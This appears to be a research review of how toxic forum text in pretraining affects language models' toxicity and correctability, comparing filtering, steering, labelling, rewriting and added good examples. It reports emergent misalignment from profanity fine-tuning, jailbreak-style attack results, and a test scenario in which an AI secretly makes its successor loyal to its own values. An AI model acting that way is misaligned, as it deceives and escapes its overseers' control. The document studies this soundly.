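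The researchers also compared the probes for the 0% and 25% models, using texts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 minority groups. The probes were more accurate in the model trained on 4chan, by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best 30.

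To measure toxic output, the team had each model continue 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much a correction damaged the model:

| 4chan share and correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0%, polite prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
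| 0%, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0%, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 0%, supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| 0%, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, polite prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
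| 10%, supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 10%, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 10% 4chan scored 49.5 on ToxiGen, worse than the clean model's 41.4. Weak steering lowered its score to 16.3, at a loss of 2.65. The clean model reached 19.8 only with strong steering, and its loss rose to 2.88. The 0.23 difference in loss means the weakly steered 4chan model gave each correct token about 26% more probability on average.

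The advantage is much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. Medium steering brought the 4chan model to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brought the clean model to 13.3 at 2.88, which is practically a tie. Li and colleagues write that their weakly steered model outperformed all the baselines, but it did so only on ToxiGen. The team trained its probes on ToxiGen texts, which may be why steering did so well there.

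The results for preference training (DPO) are more convincing, and DPO is closer than steering to what developers normally do. After DPO, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, against 38.9 and 29.7 for the clean model, and the two models' losses were almost equal. However, DPO had hardly any effect on the clean model, which had started at 41.4 and 31.2. The team used UltraFeedback, a general collection of ranked answers. A developer who wanted a polite model would probably add rankings that specifically penalise abuse, which might help the clean model much more. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, the 4chan text improved the scores by only about two points.

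Adding more 4chan data didn't always reduce toxicity. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was slightly lower at 15% (26.9) than at 10%, but rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment and don't recommend 25%.

Strong steering badly damaged the 4chan model. Its loss of 3.23 means that it gave correct tokens, on average, only about 54% as much probability as it did without steering. This damage also makes it harder to interpret a test in which the team attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, a gap of that size could be chance, and some of it may be because the 4chan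 model had become worse at answering anything.

### Gaps in the explanation

Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in Olmo-1B. That would require knowing the directions of the other features, which is feasible only in a toy model. For the real models, they measured how well probes detect toxicity, but a concept can be easy to detect even if its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that 4chan text made these models easier to correct, and weaker evidence that reduced entanglement is the reason.

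The experiment also didn't compare the 4chan posts with other kinds of added text. The posts contained slang, arguments and short casual replies as well as abuse, so adding the same number of tokens from a friendly forum might have produced some of the benefit. Perspective scored all the output, so any mistakes it makes about slang or dialect affect every number in the table.

A sharper representation of abuse could also have a drawback. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models use overlapping features to represent warning about a behaviour and performing it. If this is true of insults, steering a model away from them may make it worse at discussing or moderating them. Li and colleagues tested detection only in models without steering, so this question remains open.

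### Longer training runs

Olmo-1B was trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens in this experiment, while current models train on trillions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the argument on longer runs, but none repeats the experiment of adding raw forum abuse to the training data and then steering the model.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmful content from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on either the unfiltered pages or only those that scored 0. Both models went through the same post-training, which included safety examples, and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model trained on unfiltered pages and 43.8% of the time against the one trained on the safest pages. Maini and colleagues think the second model did worse because it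 had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them.

This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that filtering can backfire, but the outcome here is complying with requests for malware rather than writing insults. Maini and colleagues don't recommend leaving the harmful text unchanged. They got their best results by rewriting it and adding explanations, and they regard corrections made after pretraining as fragile. Their figures for the unfiltered model support that view, because its safety training worked well until the mathematics examples undid much of it.

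*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of data in training runs of 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of those compared. The earlier in training the safety material began, the more cleanly a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless text. Both findings fit the idea that exposure sharpens a model's representation of harm. But the exposure came from rewritten passages, refusals and warning tags, so it's unclear how much raw abuse would have helped.

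The text a model is trained on last may also matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took two copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 49 billion tokens, and trained each on 500 million more. The first copy got ordinary web text, and the second got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the first copy but by only 24 in the second. The preference data was again UltraFeedback, which had made Li's models less toxic, so the same later training can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another.

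In the study by Lu and colleagues, the protection almost vanished when the added text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. Nobody knows whether a model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain amount, so it is unclear how the 4chan result applies to large models. Li's best mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If the amount counts, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would include enough abuse even if only 0.04% of them were abusive, and adding more would be pointless. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) gives some reason to think the amount counts, since it finds that concepts become steerable at different points in training. Li's clean model may not have reached that point for toxicity. If the share counts, as the result from Lu and colleagues suggests, a developer would have to add hundreds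 of billions of abusive tokens to match the 10% mixture.

Steering may also work less well on finished assistants than on the base models that Li and colleagues steered. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested steering for honesty on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 at each stage of post-training. In the ordinary assistant, the steerability score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 at the end. In the reasoning version, DPO lowered the score from 4.2 to 1.2, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 6.4, so post-training doesn't always make a model harder to steer. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which steering performed poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. If the same is true for toxicity, the case for keeping toxic text depends more on Li and colleagues' DPO results than on the steering results in their headline claim.

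### Toxicity and dangerous knowledge

The argument for exposure doesn't extend to everything a developer might want to filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They kept 1.8-billion-parameter models from learning medical text, then trained them to refuse medical questions while answering others. Replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder made the model easier to control. It refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary questions by mistake. A model filtered by removing whole documents learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

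Rathi and Radford consider their results consistent with Li's. A model that has never learned medical terms can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, but an insult usually consists of familiar words, and the model has to recognise that their combination is hostile. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes a similar distinction after finding that filtering gave lasting protection against knowledge related to biological weapons. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also favours keeping toxic text so that models can learn to represent bad outputs, but suggests that developers may need to filter especially harmful examples of AI behaviour.

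### Consequences for dialect speakers

If developers keep forum text in the corpus, no pretraining filter deletes AAE. But to correct the model later, someone must still decide what counts as toxic, by labelling texts for a probe or ranking answers for DPO. That step can go wrong for AAE speakers, as it did when Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2. A model with a sharper representation of toxicity might avoid this, because its toxicity direction could overlap less with the dialect. Li and colleagues didn't measure that overlap or the steered models' performance on AAE, so a developer can't tell from their results whether dialect speakers would be better off.

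## The case for labelling, rewriting or adding text

Besides deleting hostile text or leaving it alone, developers can label it, rewrite it, or keep it and add examples of the behaviour they want. In the bicycle reply, a classifier that labels one sentence at a time might mark the sentence with "pain in the ass" as bad and the advice about soaking the bolt as good, and the model would still learn from both. A rewriting model might turn the whole reply into "The bolt is difficult to remove. Soak it in oil overnight." This keeps the advice, but the reply no longer reads like a forum post.

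### Labelling text as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called conditional training. The Detoxify classifier scores every sentence in the corpus for toxicity, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence depending on its score. Pretraining then proceeds as usual, so the model learns what tends to follow each token. To get harmless text from the finished model, the developer starts it off with the "good" token.

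Bayes' rule gives the probability of a sentence after that marker:

*p*(sentence | good) = *p*(good | sentence) · *p*(sentence) / *p*(good)

The right-hand side is zero for any sentence that the classifier always marks as bad. In theory, a perfect model given the "good" marker would therefore write like a perfect model trained only on the good sentences. In practice, a model trained on the labelled text can also learn facts, grammar and what abuse looks like from the bad sentences.

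The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Without a prompt, the ordinary model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the model trained with markers. Filtering also reduced toxicity a lot but lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, while training with markers slightly raised that accuracy.

Korbak and colleagues also trained models without markers on the first 50% or 90% of the data, then with markers on the rest. Neither became as harmless as the model trained with markers from the start. This supports adding markers early, but the models that got them late also saw fewer labelled sentences, so the timing may matter less than the number of labelled sentences.

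The markers didn't make the model safe from deliberate provocation. The team had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts designed to elicit offensive replies, and build on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The model trained with markers stayed far less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, wrote their labels in plain English. They cut the corpus into chunks of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. They put a label such as "This is a toxic post" before most chunks that scored 0.5 or above, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most that scored below 0.1. About 65% of chunks had no label. In another version, the label was a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1".

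The team tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, putting the non-toxic instruction before every prompt. In models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 61% on average. A filter that replaced the toxic chunks with harmless ones cut it by 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% with the instruction and 19.6% with the filter.

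About 54 of the 61 percentage points of benefit came from the instruction given at the time of use. Without that instruction, a model trained on labelled text therefore seems to be no less toxic than one trained on filtered text, and possibly more. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone can put the toxic instruction before a prompt and get toxic text. A company that runs its own chatbot can control what comes before the prompt, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't.

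Their detection results complicate the argument that a model must read abuse to recognise it. The filter that replaced toxic chunks improved detection of offensive and biased text by 2.5%, slightly more than the plain-English labels did (1.3%). Detection got 8% worse when the team deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them. As in Longpre's experiments, some of the apparent harm from filtering may come simply from the loss of text.

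Both labelling methods rely on classifiers, so they inherit the classifiers' mistakes about African American English (AAE). A harmless AAE sentence with the wrong label stays in the corpus, so the model can still learn to understand it. But the model also learns to group such sentences with the bad ones, and will probably avoid the dialect when asked for good text, though neither team measured this.

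These experiments are from early 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards, but Google soon used labelling in a large commercial model, PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues note that Google got good results on toxicity after adding such tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Labels and rewriting in Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest web pages made a model easier to misuse. Their method, Safety Pretraining, combines labels with several kinds of rewriting. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages for harm from 0 to 5 and give a short reason for each score. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the rest of the corpus, and the team used the higher score for each page, which catches more harmful pages but also produces more false positives. The score covers harm in general, including topics such as terrorism and financial advice,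 so a high score doesn't mean that a page is rude.

The open model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored from 1 to 3, keeping the information and explaining why the subject is sensitive. The team used 12 prompts, for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and the resulting corpus has more than 100 billion tokens. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal with a reason, and then turned these conversations into educational articles about ethics as well.

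One of the paper's examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, including the website's invitation to join the discussion. The rewritten version is a conversation between a child who has seen the postcard and a parent who explains what lynching was. It is more thoughtful than the original, but the opening that the paper prints mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can lose facts as well as style.

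To label unsafe passages, the team inserted a special warning token at random positions, with the number of insertions equal to 5% of the passage's length. Because the token never appears in safe text, the model learns to predict it only in harmful content.

A decoding method called Safe Beam Search uses this during generation. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations and extends each of them token by token. Safe Beam Search also checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next for each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates for which that token is most likely, then continues with the most likely of the remaining candidates. Because it screens output using the model's own predictions, it doesn't need a separate classifier like the one Welbl and colleagues used.

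Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this data. The table sets the models trained on rewritten and labelled text beside the two described earlier, all tested after safety post-training and fine-tuning on mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
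| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Articles about ethics also added | 20.0% |
| Warning token also added, with Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Hardly any harmful requests succeeded against any of the models before the mathematics training, so the differences in the table reflect how much of the safety training's effect remained afterwards. The warning token worked much better when the team introduced it in pretraining. When they introduced it only in post-training, harmful requests succeeded about 30% of the time.

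Refusals in the pretraining data unsurprisingly made models refuse more often, and they might have worked just as well if a model had invented the requests instead of deriving them from harmful web pages. The effect of rewriting alone is more relevant to deciding what to do with forum text. Rewriting reduced the success rate from 43.8% to 33.6%, which is about five points lower than the rate when the pages were left unchanged. That is a useful gain but much smaller than the headline fall from 38.8% to 8.4%.

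Sam and colleagues later varied when these interventions began. With ordinary decoding, the safest base models came from runs that used only safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and then added the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tokens. With Safe Beam Search, including these additions from the start worked best, although it made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. A developer would therefore need to know how the finished model will generate text before choosing when to introduce them.

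### Rewriting toxic passages in place

Maini and colleagues often changed a page's whole format. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried to replace only the toxic parts of a text and keep its meaning. They had the open model Qwen2.5-3B rewrite each text and used a smaller model to steer it away from toxic words. The smaller model was fine-tuned on hate speech, so it gave those words a higher probability than an ordinary model would.

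At each token, the method measures how far the two models' predictions differ. It converts this difference, δ, into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

It then picks the tokens that the hate speech model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model, and lowers their scores:

new score = old score − α · |score from the hate speech model|

When the two models make similar predictions about what comes next, α is close to zero and the method barely affects the rewriting model's output. The method suppresses more tokens, and suppresses them more strongly, when the predictions differ sharply. The team generated 18 versions of each text and chose the one with the best average of two scores, for low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original.

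Shao and colleagues present this as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, but they tested it by fine-tuning existing models on 640 rewritten hate speech texts, not by pretraining a model. They then had the models continue statements from ToxiGen. For GPT2-XL, the share of statements that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%, compared with 42% for the best of the other methods they tested. For LLaMA2-7B, the share fell from 59% to 16%. The training texts covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but toxicity also fell for statements about disability, from 40% to 19% for GPT2-XL.

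The treated models' writing became more uniform. GPT2-XL's score for the variety of its three-word sequences dropped from 0.46 to 0.22. Its continuations also got shorter, which gives toxic text fewer chances to appear. The paper used Detoxify both to help choose the rewritten texts and to score the models' output, so the models may partly have learned to produce text that Detoxify rates as non-toxic. The paper also doesn't compare the rewritten texts with 640 ordinary harmless ones, which might have had some of the same effect.

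It is also unclear how much the guide model helps. It made a large difference with GPT2-XL, where fine-tuning on texts rewritten from a prompt alone left the toxic share at 48%. With LLaMA2-7B, a prompt alone lowered the share to 25%, and an older, simpler way of contrasting the two models lowered it to 15%, slightly better than the new one.

Some of the rewritten texts are polite but still prejudiced. In one example printed in the paper, a bookseller describes feeling uneasy whenever a Black man enters the shop. Like the pamphlet sentence quoted earlier, this text contains no insult, so a word-by-word method has little to change. A model trained on a corpus cleaned this way could learn to express contempt politely.

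### Adding examples of good behaviour

A developer can also leave the corpus as it is and add text that shows what the model should do. *Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence that this can work, although the added text was about AI systems, not slang or forums.

Science fiction, safety research and other text on the web contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. The paper's hypothesis is that a model bases its assistant persona, the character it plays when told that it is an AI assistant, partly on these descriptions, and so behaves like the AI systems in them.

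The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the data. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data with roughly 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles, stories and research papers. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

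The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning that the AI would pursue aims its developers hadn't given it. In one scenario, an AI that is designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread. These are the shares of misaligned choices by the base models:

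| Pretraining data | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out discussion of AI. It also worked on the held-out scenarios, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) that asked for good conduct, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time.

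The text can be added near the end of pretraining. Introducing 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well, measured after post-training, as using about ten times as many tokens throughout. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The results have limits even for text about AI. The scenarios are multiple-choice questions, so they measure which action a model picks rather than what it would do over a long task. The team trained only one model for each mixture. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely.

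This may not carry over well to forums. The synthetic documents describe AI systems, and the test asks what an AI system would do. A forum insult is addressed by one person to another, so a model may be less likely to treat it as a description of how an assistant behaves. If the paper's hypothesis is right, a sarcastic thread about football may affect an assistant's character less than a story about a sarcastic AI. The team didn't test this, and its main results don't cover toxicity or tone.

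Adding good examples might still achieve more than deleting bad ones. Baheti and colleagues suggested that chatbots agree with offensive comments because people who disapprove mostly don't reply. Deleting the offensive threads wouldn't supply the missing replies, but a developer could add threads in which someone calmly disagrees.

Added examples would probably have to show the exact behaviour the developer wants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the good documents often describe an AI that considers a bad action and decides against it. The polite conversations used to train Blender didn't stop it from endorsing offensive comments, perhaps because they contained few such comments to disagree with. To find out whether added disagreement helps, researchers would need to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without it and compare how they respond to insults.

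### Does rewriting erase registers and dialects?

Language models mostly write standard, fairly formal prose unless asked for something else. Critics can therefore object that a model used to rewrite a forum corpus will remove its slang and dialect along with its hostility.

The words that disappeared when Shao and colleagues rewrote texts include slurs and spelling mistakes, but also words that aren't hateful, such as "mane", "collectin", the British slang word "manky", and even "pillow" and "waterfall". The team describes the loss of non-standard spellings as expected and acknowledges that its method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone. The original texts all came from a hate speech collection, so these losses don't show how much ordinary slang would survive in a general corpus.

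Language models also make harmless text more uniform when they rewrite it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports on three models that polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, along with texts from other sources. The polished versions kept the original meaning, but their writing complexity varied 21% to 50% less from text to text, depending on the model and the source. They also gave weaker clues to their writers' personal traits.

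In that experiment, 87% of the polished texts had a similarity score above 0.95, where 1 means that two texts have practically the same meaning. Shao and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose among their rewritten versions. Such a score can evidently stay high while a writer's style disappears, so it does little to protect register or dialect.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether a classifier could still identify an author's native language after a language model had rewritten their research abstract. Accuracy dropped with every rewriting model. After GPT-4o's rewrites, the classifier rarely labelled abstracts as British English and assigned more texts by other groups to American English, although nobody had asked the models to make the writing American. Research abstracts are already formal and fairly uniform, so rewriting could remove more variation from forum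 posts.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, prefer to write in AAE or standard English. It uses 17,479 tweets in AAE and their translations into standard English. The models saw the beginning of a tweet and two possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six leaned towards standard English overall, even when the beginning was in AAE. Grammatical features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly.

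A rewriting model with the same preference would probably standardise AAE even in sentences that contain nothing hostile. It could write the dialect if asked, since the researchers had a Gemini model translate the standard versions back into AAE. But asking may not be enough, because in their tests steering moved the models further towards matching the dialect than a prompt did.

Rewriting changes only the text that a classifier flags. In the corpus that Prabhumoye and colleagues used, only 4% of chunks scored 0.5 or above. But classifiers flag harmless AAE far more often than harmless standard English, so AAE would be overrepresented in the rewritten text. Rewriting has an advantage over deletion because the model would still learn what AAE speakers said, but it would get no more practice in reading their dialect than deletion would allow.

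Large-scale rewriting may also narrow the finished model's language. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, cites evidence that linguistic diversity declines when models train on synthetic text, and that making their word choices more random doesn't fully restore it. Maini and colleagues asked for a dozen different formats, which should help, but one 8-billion-parameter model wrote all of them. Their tests cover safety and general ability, but not how well the model understands slang or dialect.

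## Is it the slang or the hostility that changes behaviour?

Whether a developer should filter, correct or rewrite forum text depends on which feature of the text causes the harm. Rewriting makes sense if hostile content is the cause and casual style is harmless. If casual style itself makes behaviour worse, removing the insults won't be enough. The cause may instead be short, shallow posts, which, even if they are friendly, could teach a model to answer without thinking. It may also lie outside the training text, for example in a post-training reward, a company's instructions to its chatbot, or a page the model has just read.

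Ordinary forum text can't show whether slang or hostility changes a model's behaviour, because the two occur together. Posts on 4chan's /pol/ board are casual, short and hostile, so any of the three properties could explain why models became more toxic when Li and colleagues added such posts to the training data. Gehman and colleagues compared toxic with harmless web documents, but the toxic ones may also have been more casual. A better test changes one property and keeps the others fixed.

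### Swearing with the facts held fixed

The closest thing to a test of style alone is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), an informal experiment posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Researchers first produced emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. This experiment tests whether fine-tuning on swearing also produces it when the facts don't change.

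The author had the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B write about random Wikipedia article titles, then told another model to rewrite each answer with frequent swearing but keep the facts and advice. Two models screened out rewrites that were hostile to the reader, insulted a people or place, or added speculation. About 2,000 answers passed both checks. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the original polite answers, then gave both copies the open-ended questions from the insecure code study. In one question, the user offers to fulfil a single wish. In another, the user says only that they feel bored.

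An automatic judge scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values, but it penalised the swearing itself. It gave 10 points to a harmless reply that described the Svalbard seed vault in foul language. The author switched to another judge model and told it that profanity was acceptable. This reduced the bias, but some remained, especially against replies with a gruff or cheeky manner.

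The author therefore read the 75 replies with the worst scores and judged 10 clearly malicious, 2 selfish but not malicious, and 63 neither. The copy trained on polite answers produced no malicious replies. The automatic score distinguished poorly between replies, giving zero to two very different ones. In one, the model mocked a bored user but asked what was wrong and offered to help. In the other, the model was given a wish and demanded help finding a woman who had left the narrator, describing her in degrading sexual terms.

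The fine-tuned model's opinions seem to have changed along with its vocabulary. When it described how it would rule the world, it often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage or an almost complete ban on fossil fuels, although its training answers were about encyclopedia topics. The author thinks the model had taken on the persona of someone who swears a lot. Even its harmful replies sounded more like an unpleasant person than like the cartoon villain that training on insecure code tends to produce. This fits *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which traces emergent misalignment to internal features for a toxic persona.

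A simpler mechanism is also possible. On the web, a swear word often precedes anger or contempt, so the fine-tuning may only have made the first swear word more likely, with the rest of the reply following from it. The author proposes testing this by giving the original model a profane reply up to the first swear word and letting it continue. If its continuations are as nasty as the fine-tuned model's, the fine-tuning needn't have changed the model's persona.

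One person ran this experiment on one small model, and relatives checked 10 of the 75 judgements. The author read only the worst-scored replies, so the 10 malicious replies don't give an overall rate. The comparison was also slightly uneven because the polite copy was trained on all the original answers, not just those whose profane versions had passed the checks. The result suggests that a strong change of style can affect a model's behaviour without any hostile training examples. But frequent swearing is an extreme kind of casual style, and "lol" or a missing apostrophe might not have the same effect.

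### Answers that are out of character for an assistant

Swearing may affect a model's behaviour less because it is casual than because assistants don't normally swear. In *Will any crap cause emergent misalignment?*, also on LessWrong, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned a model on harmless answers about excrement and found that this too caused some misbehaviour on other questions. The answers were crude but not hostile, and they didn't need to contain slang.

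A commenter on that post suggested an explanation. Models are trained on many examples of how chat assistants talk. When fine-tuning rewards answers that no assistant would normally give, the model may infer that it is no longer playing the usual assistant and drop some of the assistant's good conduct too. If so, any style that is odd enough could have this effect, including a very formal one.

If this explanation is right, the profanity experiment is limited evidence about forum posts. The author fine-tuned a finished assistant, which already had a polite persona to lose. During most of pretraining there is no such persona, and a casual post is one register among many, so training on it shouldn't teach the model anything about how an assistant behaves. The same swearing might do more damage in a small fine-tuning set than in a large pretraining corpus.

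Text that is appropriate in its own setting can also cause trouble when the model copies the behaviour in other settings. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on examples that were all acceptable in their original context raised the rate of misconduct in a related context where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the rate rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

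Forum banter could work in the same way. Friends who trade mock insults in a gaming forum may enjoy it, but a stranger who asks a chatbot for help probably wouldn't. A model would do harm only if it learned the insults without their setting, and in that case neither slang nor real hostility would be the cause. The experiment didn't use forum text, though, and it fine-tuned models on narrow sets of examples, which lets a lesson spread more easily than training on a varied corpus does.

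### Harmful content in ordinary prose

There is much better evidence that harmful content can change a model's behaviour even without slang. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and wrong financial advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned each model on good answers to the same prompts. The topics, prompts and training procedure were the same, so any difference between the two versions must come from the answers.

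The team tested eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, among them abusive language, discrimination, deception and flattery. It left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code couldn't fail simply by writing more of it. For each kind of misbehaviour, the team expressed the change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

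Here *r* is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards. A model whose rate rises from 20% to 60% has a Δ of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

The good answers caused almost no change, while the bad ones made most of the models misbehave more. For abusive language, the average Δ over the 13 datasets was 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-14B. A model can evidently become more abusive after learning from text that needn't contain slang or insults. But wrong advice about money is harmful rather than hostile, so this is better evidence that content matters than that hostility in particular does.

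The study also gives two reasons for caution about the profanity experiment. First, models differed greatly in how easily they changed, with overall averages ranging from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, so a result from one Llama model is weak evidence about other models. (The Qwen figure may be so low because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.) Second, the profanity experiment used the eight standard questions, which miss a good deal. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models in the study gave essentially no misaligned answers to those questions, yet their average Δ for discrimination was 0.18.

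Fine-tuning also made every model's answers less coherent on average, and two models lost more than five percentage points on tests of ability. Domingues and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on a single misalignment score can mistake this kind of damage for misconduct. The profanity experiment also produced more incoherent replies, so some of its low scores may reflect incoherence rather than misalignment.

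### Short and popular tweets

Some researchers suspect that shallow text changes behaviour, whether it is polite or rude. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, borrowed a popular term for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people. They trained four small assistant models further on tweets and tested whether "junk" tweets did more harm than others. They drew the tweets from a million public posts on Twitter, now called X, and defined junk in two ways.

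The engagement definition ignores a tweet's content. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 combined likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The quality definition relies on GPT-4o-mini, which marked tweets as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam or boasts about a perfect lifestyle. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens. After training on the tweets, every model went through the same short round of fine-tuning on example answers.

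The team reported results for Llama 3 8B in the most detail:

| Measure | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets | High-quality tweets | Low-quality tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning (accuracy) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (risk score) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
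| Psychopathy score | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism score | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Agreeableness score | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

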